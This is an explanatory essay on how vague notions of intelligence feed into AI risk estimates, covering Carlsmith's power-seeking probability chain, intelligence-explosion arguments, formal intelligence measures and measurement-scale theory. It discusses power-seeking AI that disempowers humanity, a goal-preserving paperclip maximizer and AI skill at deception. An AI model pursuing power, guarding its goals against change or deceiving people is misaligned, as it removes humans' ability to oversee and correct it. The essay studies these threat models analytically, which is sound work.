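# Intelligence as a quantity in AI risk estimates, and concrete measures of capability advantage

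## How intelligence enters estimates of AI risk

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability or size of a specified harm from artificial intelligence by a specified date, such as "a 5% chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070". Many such estimates start from the premises that AI will become far more intelligent than people and that whoever is far more intelligent will end up with more control over events. The estimates differ enormously. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, mentions some theorists who expect human extinction by default and others who doubt that the danger is significant.

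Critics of these estimates ask what anyone has measured, since intelligence has no agreed definition or unit. *Intelligence*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook from the French organisation CeSIA, illustrates the problem with an example from physics, where "it moved 5" means nothing without a unit such as metres or feet. "Far more intelligent" seems to have the same problem, and a percentage based on it may look more exact than it is.

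People who take the risk seriously have answered in two ways. Some defend intelligence as a real but rough quantity. Others say the argument never depended on the word, and they talk about capabilities instead. A capability is what a system can do on a specified kind of task under specified conditions. A capability advantage is the gap between an AI and a named group of people on a named task or resource.

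### A probability built from six claims

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a step-by-step risk estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The worry is that AI systems with objectives their designers did not intend might try to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective, and that people might permanently lose control.

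Carlsmith split this story into six claims about the period up to 2070, and gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier claims are true. Probabilities of this sort are conditional, and to get the probability of the whole story one multiplies them:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The upright bar means "given". The last column of the table shows how the total shrinks with each step.

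| Claim, by 2070 | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
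| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A system with agentic planning uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people and their surroundings. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures.

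Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the six claims. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the individual claims, so readers cannot tell which ones he had revised.

Carlsmith called the number subjective and unstable, and said that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he put low-end and then high-end figures into every step of the same argument, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

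Carlsmith listed several problems with the chain form. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. As a check, he compressed the argument into three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he more or less admitted, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six claims.

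One reviewer thought that the whole framing pushed readers toward low risk estimates. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* contrasts asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe with asking how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under the second question, safety is the outcome that requires many steps. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safe outcome requires five independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance. The chance that all five go right is about 33%, which leaves a 67% risk even though each step is likely to succeed.

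The arithmetic is sound in both layouts, but they can lead the person filling in the numbers to make different mistakes. Still, Carlsmith's layout lets other people dispute each number separately. A reader in 2026 who now considers the first claim practically certain can replace 65% with 100%, keep the other numbers, and get about 8%.

### Tasks that confer power

Carlsmith uses the word "intelligence" in his introduction but not in the six claims. He uses it as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and invites anyone who dislikes the label to substitute the list. He grants that the cluster has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparison, since houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack.

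The first claim is about advanced capability rather than intelligence. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some group of tasks that, when done very well, bring real power in today's world. Carlsmith has in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The "system" may be many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate the tasks more or less fully. Carlsmith meant the condition to be weaker than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", since a system could be dangerous without meeting either description.

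Other writers also prefer "capability" to "intelligence" when discussing AI risk. Bales and colleagues say the power-seeking argument does not depend on any unified notion of general intelligence, and suggest "supercapability" as a better name for what it does depend on. CeSIA quotes the researcher Victoria Krakovna, who advises discussing AI risk in terms of capabilities because "intelligence" prompts questions about consciousness, or lets listeners dismiss the risk on the ground that nobody has defined the word.

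This standard is easier to test than intelligence in general. One can set up a contest between an AI and the best human hackers, but it is much less clear what contest would settle which of them is more intelligent overall. Carlsmith concedes that his standard is still imprecise and that the tasks which bring power change with technology and society. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he deliberately chose one that includes some systems too weak to threaten anybody. The definition also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't distinguish a program slightly better than the best human strategist from one that no human strategist could follow.

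Readers need a few more terms to check claims about capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A base model is a language model that has had only the first, general stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions, holds a conversation or carries out long tasks. A human baseline is the combination of people, tools, time and organisation that an AI is compared with.

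Whether an AI is "better than humans" can depend on which humans it is compared with. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* observes that even people who define general AI as AI that matches humans at most tasks can disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Carlsmith's definition uses the best humans, but he warns that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have good technology, including AI that does what they want.

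### Intelligence itself as the quantity

An older argument does rely directly on intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

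Good did not write this mainly as a warning. The paper's abstract begins by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in his famous line that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, Good added the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition when quoting the passage.

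Good's definition compares people and machines activity by activity, so it doesn't need a single number for intelligence. A machine that beats everyone at every activity is ahead however the activities are weighted. The intelligence explosion is harder to describe this way because it involves something that grows. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that drawing an exponential curve of intelligence over time assumes that intelligences can be ordered along the vertical axis.

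The simplest mathematical version makes the assumption plain. Let I stand for intelligence, and suppose that a machine improves its own intelligence at a rate proportional to what it already has:

dI/dt = kI, and therefore I(t) = I₀eᵏᵗ

Here I₀ is the starting level and k measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, objects that this kind of equation needs a single variable to differentiate. If intelligence is a mix of separate abilities, there may be no such variable, and a machine would have to improve each ability in its own way and keep them in balance. A commenter on the essay called the single quantity a red herring, since an AI could make progress on several variables at once. That seems right, because growth in several abilities could feed on itself if each one helps to improve the others. But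 a model of that growth would have to specify which abilities help which, and by how much, and the one-line equation does not.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book that essay criticized, defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also described AI as starting far below the human baseline, reaching rough parity with it, later matching the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally going far beyond that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this passage as a clear case of treating intelligence as a single scale on which every mind has a position.

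Yet Bostrom also illustrated how little we might learn from a number on that line. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, he supposes that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and remarks that we would not know what it could actually do. Test makers usually set the average human score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so this AI would score about 424 standard deviations above the average. No human has ever scored in that range, so there are no human achievements to give the score a meaning. The AI might even be a collection of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with superhuman efficiency and can do little else.

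Bostrom's argument about how an AI might gain power relies on specific abilities: improving AI itself, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He takes this approach even though he is the writer critics most often accuse of treating intelligence as a single quantity. Carlsmith's tasks look much the same.

### What the vagueness can damage

Vagueness about intelligence can weaken both claims about the size of an advantage and claims about the probability of a harm. It weakens them in different ways, which people often confuse.

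"This AI is a hundred times as intelligent as a person" has no definite content without a unit of intelligence, and more evidence would not give it any. "There is a 5% chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070" needs no such unit, because it is about an event. A bookmaker can set odds on a football match without a unit of footballing ability, because everyone will agree afterwards on who won. Carlsmith similarly thought that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous in meaning than some of the claims leading up to it.

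The comparison with the bookmaker is limited because bookmakers have the results of thousands of earlier matches, while nobody has a record of AI disempowering a species. The event also has to be clearly defined. A commenter in the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that one can lower an estimate of misalignment risk simply by defining the category narrowly and counting some of the bad outcomes under a different heading. Without a track record, a forecaster has to reason from causes, and if one of those causes is "the AI will be vastly more intelligent than us", the problem with size affects the probability after all.

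Critics raise three objections, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. The first concerns meaning, because people may use "more intelligent" in different senses or change the sense partway through an argument. The second concerns scale, because someone could settle on a meaning, and even rank minds by it, without being able to say how far apart two of them are. The third concerns the conversion of greater ability into greater power over events. Even a good measurement of an AI's advantage could leave open how much power that advantage would bring against people trying to stop it.

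In Carlsmith's chain, the conversion step falls mostly within the fifth claim, that costly misbehaviour leads to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. With the other five figures fixed, raising the fifth from 40% to 80% brings the overall risk to about 10%, and lowering it to 4% brings the risk to about 0.5%. Choosing 80% over 4% only because the AI will be "vastly" intelligent therefore makes the estimate twenty times higher on the basis of one imprecise word. Carlsmith instead justified 40% by arguing that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control, but that a world that had already let things get that bad might well fail to recover.

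## What "more intelligent" can mean

People who argue about AI risk use "more intelligent" in several senses, and a system can be ahead in one sense and behind in another. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions 71 definitions of intelligence that the AI researcher Shane Legg collected: 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. It criticizes the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists for assuming a human mind, which makes them awkward to apply to a machine.

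### Achieving goals in many environments

Writers on AI risk often quote a definition from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what existing definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *What is Intelligence?*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, defends this approach on practical grounds. Outsiders can measure performance without first working out how a machine produces it, and performance determines whether an AI could replace workers or improve itself.

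Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. A game of guessing how many of two coins will land heads is an environment, and so is chess.
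- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

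There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit of complexity. Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10, with weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earned half the available reward in each would score about 0.063, while a specialist that earned all of it in the complex one and none in the simple one would score about 0.001. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, so it has very low universal intelligence.

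It is unclear where people would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Without a known human score, the scale is hard to use for measuring how far an AI is ahead of people.

Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that the measure is only a theoretical definition and is not suited to evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also criticizes the weights, because performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determines nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about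 twelve characters of ordinary text. Running a company or breaking into a computer network would presumably take a much longer description, so the tasks that matter most for AI risk barely affect the score.

### Choosing the reference machine

K also depends on the programming language, which theorists fix by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine lengthens the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. That is harmless for many purposes, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

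Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents comes out ahead. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if one kept to simple machines. Eight years later Hutter helped to show how bad it could get without that restriction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on a given reference machine. In simplified form, one of their proofs goes like this:

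1. Find the first action that AIXI takes.
2. Describe an environment in which that action brings zero reward for ever, and any other first action brings maximum reward for ever.
3. Choose a new reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it receives 99.9% of the total weight.

On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that, for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

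These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But ruling them out requires an account of what a natural machine is, and they knew of none that worked. One could allow only machines that translate easily to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. A universal intelligence score is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the machine, though this doesn't suggest that a sensible choice would rank a do-nothing program above a current AI model.

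A definition could avoid weights by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, but this requires limiting which environments count. Leike and Hutter proved that it cannot work across all computable environments, because whenever one agent beats another somewhere, some other environment rewards the loser and punishes the winner. Good's activity-by-activity comparison of people and machines has roughly this form, and he restricted it to the intellectual activities of people. Bostrom restricted his comparison to "domains of interest". The result of either comparison depends heavily on which activities or domains someone chooses to include.

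### Efficiency, tests and learning

In their 2012 work on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted to account for the resources an agent uses as well as what it achieves. They adopted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that intelligence is optimization power divided by resources used, where optimization power is an agent's ability to steer the world toward outcomes it prefers.

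One measure of that power is how many random tries it would take to do as well. If it would take a million, the solution represents log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimization. *How to measure optimisation power*, another forum post, points out that this measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI that found a plan ten thousand bits harder to come up with than the human plan might not be much of a threat if the plan were only slightly better.

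The argument for dividing by resources is that otherwise a program that blindly tries every possibility gets the highest score. Legg and Hutter counter with an imaginary rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. It is also unclear what to divide by. A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that a resource is anything that can serve several goals but, once spent on one, is unavailable for the others. Time, money and computer memory all fit this definition, but they have no common unit.

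Test performance is a simpler standard. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter think this is less silly than it sounds, since we can only observe a general ability through particular tasks. But human tests can mislead when given to machines, because a machine may be good at the test questions and at little else. This could be true of Bostrom's imagined AI with an IQ of 6,455.

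The AI researcher François Chollet objects to equating intelligence with skill. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it at the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have anticipated, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this as a ratio, the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats quick learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday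 notion reduces to it.

These definitions can rank the same systems differently. In an invented example, system A solves 90 out of 100 tasks after studying 10,000 examples, and uses 1,000 units of computing power. System B starts with the same built-in knowledge and solves 60 of the tasks after studying 100 examples, using 10 units. A solves more tasks, but B solves about 67 times as many per unit of computing power and per example studied. If the tasks involve hacking, A is more dangerous, provided its owner can pay for the computing. An estimate of near-term danger should therefore be based on what a system can do with the resources it will have, and either kind of efficiency can rank systems in the wrong order for this purpose. Efficiency matters more for predicting future capabilities, because a system that learns quickly may soon have skills that nobody has tested yet.

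In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead divided the idea by how a mind might be superior. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Speed and the number of minds can be measured in units. At ten thousand times human speed, a mind would do 80,000 hours of work in an eight-hour day, about as much as a person does in a forty-year career. Quality has no such unit, and Bostrom explained it largely by analogy with the gap between people and other animals. He thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

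### Winning by definition

How strong the central claim of the risk argument is depends on which of these definitions is used. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out that argument to look for gaps in it. One step is that superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future, because its far greater intelligence would make it better able than people to get power and resources.

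If intelligence means success at achieving one's goals, and an AI and humanity want incompatible things, then it is nearly true by definition that the more intelligent side will get its way. The hard part is showing that AI will be more intelligent than people, because under this definition that requires showing that the AI would prevail, which exam results cannot do.

If intelligence instead means test performance, the premise is easy to support, because AI systems already beat most people on many tests. But whether high scorers win conflicts is then an open question, and answering it requires evidence about how ability turns into power. An argument is flawed if it uses test scores to show that AI will be more intelligent, then switches to the goal-achieving sense to conclude that AI will win.

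Universal intelligence is an average over environments, but people live in one particular world. The better reasoner does better on average but is not guaranteed to win any single contest, and losing control to AI would be a single contest. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the money. After a dozen rounds any sensible player would keep saying yes, but in the thirteenth round yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

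### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more specific accusation in 2021. As Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports it, they reduced the case for AI risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
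2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

These premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon thought that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, a full set of human cognitive abilities raised to a far higher level, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might turn the world into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. But a machine that greatly exceeded people in every domain of interest would also exceed them at ethics, and would surely notice that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. Müller and Cannon tried reading both premises in one sense and then both in the other, and tentatively concluded that the argument fails either way.

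Häggström, a mathematician, replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reason about ethics and might sometimes reflect on its own goals. But it can only judge a new goal by its present one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will usually keep that goal, because keeping it leads to more paperclips. Häggström allows exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to smash the machine unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promised 10^17 paperclips in return, the machine would agree in order to get more paperclips.

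This reply depends on a view about ethics, as Häggström concedes. Müller and Cannon are right that the machine would change its behavior if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them is enough to make an agent obey them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but gives this some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

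Häggström seems to have the better case against the narrower charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument can leave ethics off its list of abilities. A system that far outperformed people at hacking, strategy and research would be dangerous whether or not it was good at moral philosophy, and Carlsmith's tasks that confer power do not include moral philosophy. But the first premise also contains the phrase "out of human control", and settling on one meaning of intelligence does not establish that part.

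### What is supposed to grow

The economist Robin Hanson has mocked the idea of an intelligence explosion by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". In his version, somebody discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including at the theory itself, and soon makes the whole world better. This sounds silly because "better" just summarizes many unrelated improvements, and there is no reason to expect one theory behind them all. Hanson suspected that "intelligent" similarly summarizes being good at many mental tasks.

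The comparison weakens the case for explosive growth more than the case for danger. Hanson in effect granted this in a reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, reproduced in the forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. He wrote that what matters is that our descendants could have more capacity than we do and different values, whether that capacity comes from intelligence or from raw physical power. Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as efficiency, but the passage Hanson quotes from them lists abilities in which machines might surpass us, including manufacturing, scientific discovery and social charisma, and makes no use of efficiency.

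In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad takes the doubts about general intelligence seriously but grants the concept for the sake of argument, because he thinks the claims about rapid growth fail anyway. He asks for a definition only when the claimed increases in intelligence become extreme. The best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who claims this must explain in what sense it is true, and then why intelligence in that sense would bring extraordinary powers.

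The philosopher David Chalmers offered a way around the problem in 2010. He argued that an intelligence explosion requires only one capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again, even if there is no single thing called general intelligence. If that capacity is correlated with other abilities that people care about, those abilities will grow along with it. On this view, "intelligence" is a convenient label that the argument doesn't need.

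That answers Hanson's joke, if such a capacity exists. The obvious candidate is skill at designing AI. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines, so the example cannot show that intelligence is what amplifies itself. The example still fails if the claim is only about design ability, because Turing's machines arguably could not design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person was perhaps not small.

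The outcome also depends heavily on how steadily the capacity amplifies itself. If every generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% better, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the original. If each gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), no successor is ever 2.7 times as good as the original. Both calculations assume that "10% better" at designing AI has a meaning, so Chalmers's version still needs a scale, though only for that one capacity.

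### Saying "capabilities" instead

CeSIA quotes Victoria Krakovna's advice to talk about capabilities. She suggested replacing "superintelligence" with "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities". People tend to say that each new AI achievement isn't true intelligence, and she thought arguments about danger should not get stuck on that objection. She also observed that the word "intelligence" makes people think of being good at mathematics rather than politics, although skill at manipulating people may be closer to what would make an AI dangerous. She did not want to ban the word, which researchers who study whether AI systems really understand the world may still need.

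Readers of Krakovna's proposal saw a drawback in listing capabilities, which can suggest that developers could build only the safe ones. One reader asked why, if the danger comes from an AI that is very good at deception, developers don't just avoid building such an AI. Krakovna agreed that people might take it that way, but answered that skill at deception arises as a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world.

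Another commenter recommended several phrases, including "cognitive ability", because that term makes it clearer why such different capabilities often improve together. A robot arm's strength is also a capability, but nobody expects a stronger arm to be better at planning. The point seems fair, since a list of capabilities doesn't explain why progress on one should bring progress on the others, while "cognitive ability" at least suggests a common cause. Correlations between AI systems' scores on different tests provide some evidence about whether there is one. If capabilities do rise together, a forecaster who sees rapid progress in programming has some reason to expect it in persuasion and strategy as well. Otherwise, each dangerous capability needs its own forecast.

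## Why ranking minds does not measure the distance between them

Even if everyone agreed on what "more intelligent" means and could rank a chimpanzee, a person and an AI, they still might not know whether the AI was slightly ahead of the person or far ahead. Similarly, you can't tell from the finishing order of a race whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. A clock can measure the gap in a race, but it is not obvious that anyone has an equivalent for minds.

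### What different kinds of numbers allow

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). A British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members disagreed mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens answered that measurement comes in several forms. A scale's form depends on how much its numbers can be changed while the scale still serves the same purpose.

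| Scale | Changes that leave it just as good | What one can say with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | A is above B | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | A is twice B | Length, weight |

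Stevens also listed a nominal scale, on which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps are equal on both scales, so the temperature rose by the same amount twice whichever scale is used. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so whether one reading is "twice as hot" as another depends on where the scale's zero is.

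Stevens thought that intelligence tests produce ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and saw no need to define zero intelligence. Calling one mind "a hundred times as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale, which Stevens did not claim these tests provide.

Statisticians have disputed this scheme. Stevens held that, strictly speaking, averages should not be used with ordinal scales, though he admitted that they often give useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his categories to guide statistical software ignore decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. That dispute is mostly about which calculations a researcher may run. Even someone who sides with the critics can accept that if two sets of numbers represent the facts equally well, a conclusion that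 follows from only one of them needs further support.

### How test makers produce an IQ

An IQ score begins as a rank. Test makers give the test to a sample of people, often a few thousand, and work out what share of people of the same age each raw score beats. They then use a bell curve to turn that share into a number:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of people below it. Someone who does better than 50% of people gets 100, better than 84% gets 115, and better than 97.7% gets 130.

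The number of correct answers on an IQ test affects a person's score only by determining their rank among test-takers. If everybody became much better at reasoning overnight but kept the same rank, test makers would recalibrate the test and everybody would have the same IQ as before.

IQ scores are assigned by ranking people's test results and fitting the ranks to a bell curve. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking about 34% of the population, and going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. Both steps are 15 points because of this scoring method, which doesn't require showing that they involve the same amount of extra ability.

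IQ is based on rank, so the number of people tested also limits how high it can be measured. In a sample of 2,000, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and higher scores depend on extrapolation. Testing all eight billion people alive would extend the scale to about 195. Bostrom's hypothetical AI with an IQ of 6,455 would need a rank of one in roughly 10^39,000, which is more people than will ever exist.

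### Steady progress or an explosion

Suppose an AI scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years on a test that only ranks. Progress looks steady, at 10 points a year. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which are just as good for ranking because the order is the same. But the gains are now 300 and 500, so progress seems to be accelerating. Taking logarithms of the original scores instead gives about 1.00, 1.30 and 1.48, and progress seems to be slowing down.

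Stevens used squaring as a test. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares every value, it isn't even an interval scale.

The exponential equation for an intelligence explosion, I(t) = I₀eᵏᵗ, has the same problem. Plotted against time, I curves upward ever more steeply, but its logarithm, ln I₀ + kt, is a straight line. If we know only the order of minds, we have no reason to measure intelligence by I rather than by its logarithm, so "intelligence is growing exponentially" isn't yet a claim about the world. The same is true of the reassuring claim that AI progress must be slowing because this year's gain in points was smaller than last year's.

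Some claims about growth remain true however intelligence is scaled. Time already has a unit, so "AI went from the level of an average programmer to the level of the best in two years" is true whatever numbers we assign to the two levels. Forecasters can also track a quantity with a true zero, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI can complete at a set success rate.

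### Is mental ability a quantity at all?

Psychologists haven't found equal units of intelligence, though such units may exist. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks his profession has mostly assumed that they do when it should have checked. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, calls an attribute a quantity only if its amounts add up as lengths do. A five-metre length consists of a two-metre length and a three-metre length, and the difference between any two lengths is itself a length. Intelligence might not have this structure, and might have only an order from less to more.

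Michell describes how to test a claim of this sort. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensations by counting just noticeable differences, treating each one as a unit. He thought these differences added up by definition and saw nothing to test. But suppose a listener hears six tones, A to F, and judges that the step from A to B is as big as the step from D to E, and that the step from B to C is as big as the step from E to F. If the steps add up, the step from A to C must equal the step from D to F. If the listener judges those two steps unequal, that is evidence against treating these differences as quantities.

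According to Michell, researchers on intelligence made the same omission. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general ability contributes to performance on every intellectual task. He tested how many abilities his theory needed, but not whether any of them was a quantity. Edward Thorndike conceded that psychologists measured "by relative position" while physicists measured in units, but said that relative position could be just as exact.

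Michell also blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Any consistent way of assigning numbers satisfies that definition. In one university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement. Thirty-nine used a version of Stevens's definition, and none used the physicists' definition, that measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit.

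Michell later described psychometrics, the science of mental testing, as pathological, because its practitioners accepted an untested hypothesis and disguised the fact. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that modern test theory does expose the hypothesis to evidence. Their main example is the Rasch model, which gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

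P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

In this model, a person whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (β) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is about 73%. The model predicts a pattern of right and wrong answers across many people and questions, and psychometricians often reject such models because real answers don't fit the predicted pattern.

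A bad fit doesn't show which assumption failed. Ability might not be a quantity, the test might draw on two abilities, or the curve might have the wrong shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept this, but point out that scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own. They also concede Michell's objection that psychologists often add up the correct answers and call the total a measurement without justifying it.

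Michell stood by his accusation in his response, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, insisting that it was against psychometricians and not their models. He repeated the accusation in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), where he complained that students of psychometrics don't learn the theory that would let them ask whether mental attributes are quantities.

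The dispute over whether psychometrics is a pathological science matters little for AI risk. Borsboom and Mellenbergh make a good case that researchers can gather evidence about whether an ability is a quantity. But that evidence must come from a particular test and the people who took it, and a statistical model that fits human test takers well wouldn't automatically fit an AI far above all of them.

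### Elo ratings

Chess players do have a scale on which differences mean something. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

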